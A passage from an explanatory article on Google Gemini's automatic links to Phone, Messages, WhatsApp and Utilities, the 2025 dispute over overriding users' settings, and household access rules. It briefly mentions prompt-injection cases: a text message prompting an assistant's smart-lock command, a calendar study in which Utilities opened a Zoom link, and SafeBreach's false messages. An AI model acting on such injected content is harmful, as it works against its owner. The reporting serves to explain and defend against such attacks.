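Such a standard could help a lock maker confirm that a command came from a particular owner's assistant, and it could leave a better record of what happened. But like today's access tokens, it wouldn't by itself show whether the owner or a text message had prompted the command. NIST has asked about prompt injection, so the project could address this, but its work so far is aimed at organisations, and a household may need different rules for a partner, a lodger and a child.

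### Why so much works automatically

Google says on its WhatsApp page that it connects Messages and WhatsApp automatically to help people "quickly get started". The policy caused an argument in mid-2025, when Google announced that Gemini could use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities even for people who had turned off Gemini Apps Activity. Turning that setting off had previously cut Gemini off from calls and texts, according to Laptop Mag's *Google Gemini is about to control your messages and calls*, which accused Google of overriding people's choices.

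9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a 'concerning' privacy change* defended the change. The setting determines whether Google saves people's prompts in an activity log, so separating it from the phone's controls lets someone make a call through Gemini without keeping that record. This improves privacy, but it doesn't justify turning the controls on for people who had used the old setting to keep Gemini out of their calls and texts. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now read your WhatsApp chats without you knowing* objected that these people would have to opt out, and Android Authority reported that Google's email didn't clearly explain how.

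TechRadar's headline overstates what the connection does, since Google describes it as a way to make calls and send messages. Incoming WhatsApp messages reach Gemini through notifications, which need a separate permission. Utilities is the more worrying of the automatic connections for security, because it opened the Zoom link in the calendar study and SafeBreach's false messages came in through it.

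Accessibility is a stronger argument for letting people do more by voice than for connecting everything in advance. Someone who can't easily use a touchscreen may struggle with each extra approval. But Gemini already offers to connect Google Home the first time someone asks it to control a device. If Google handled Utilities the same way, owners would have to approve the connection only once, and Utilities would stay disconnected for people who never ask Gemini to read their notifications or open links.
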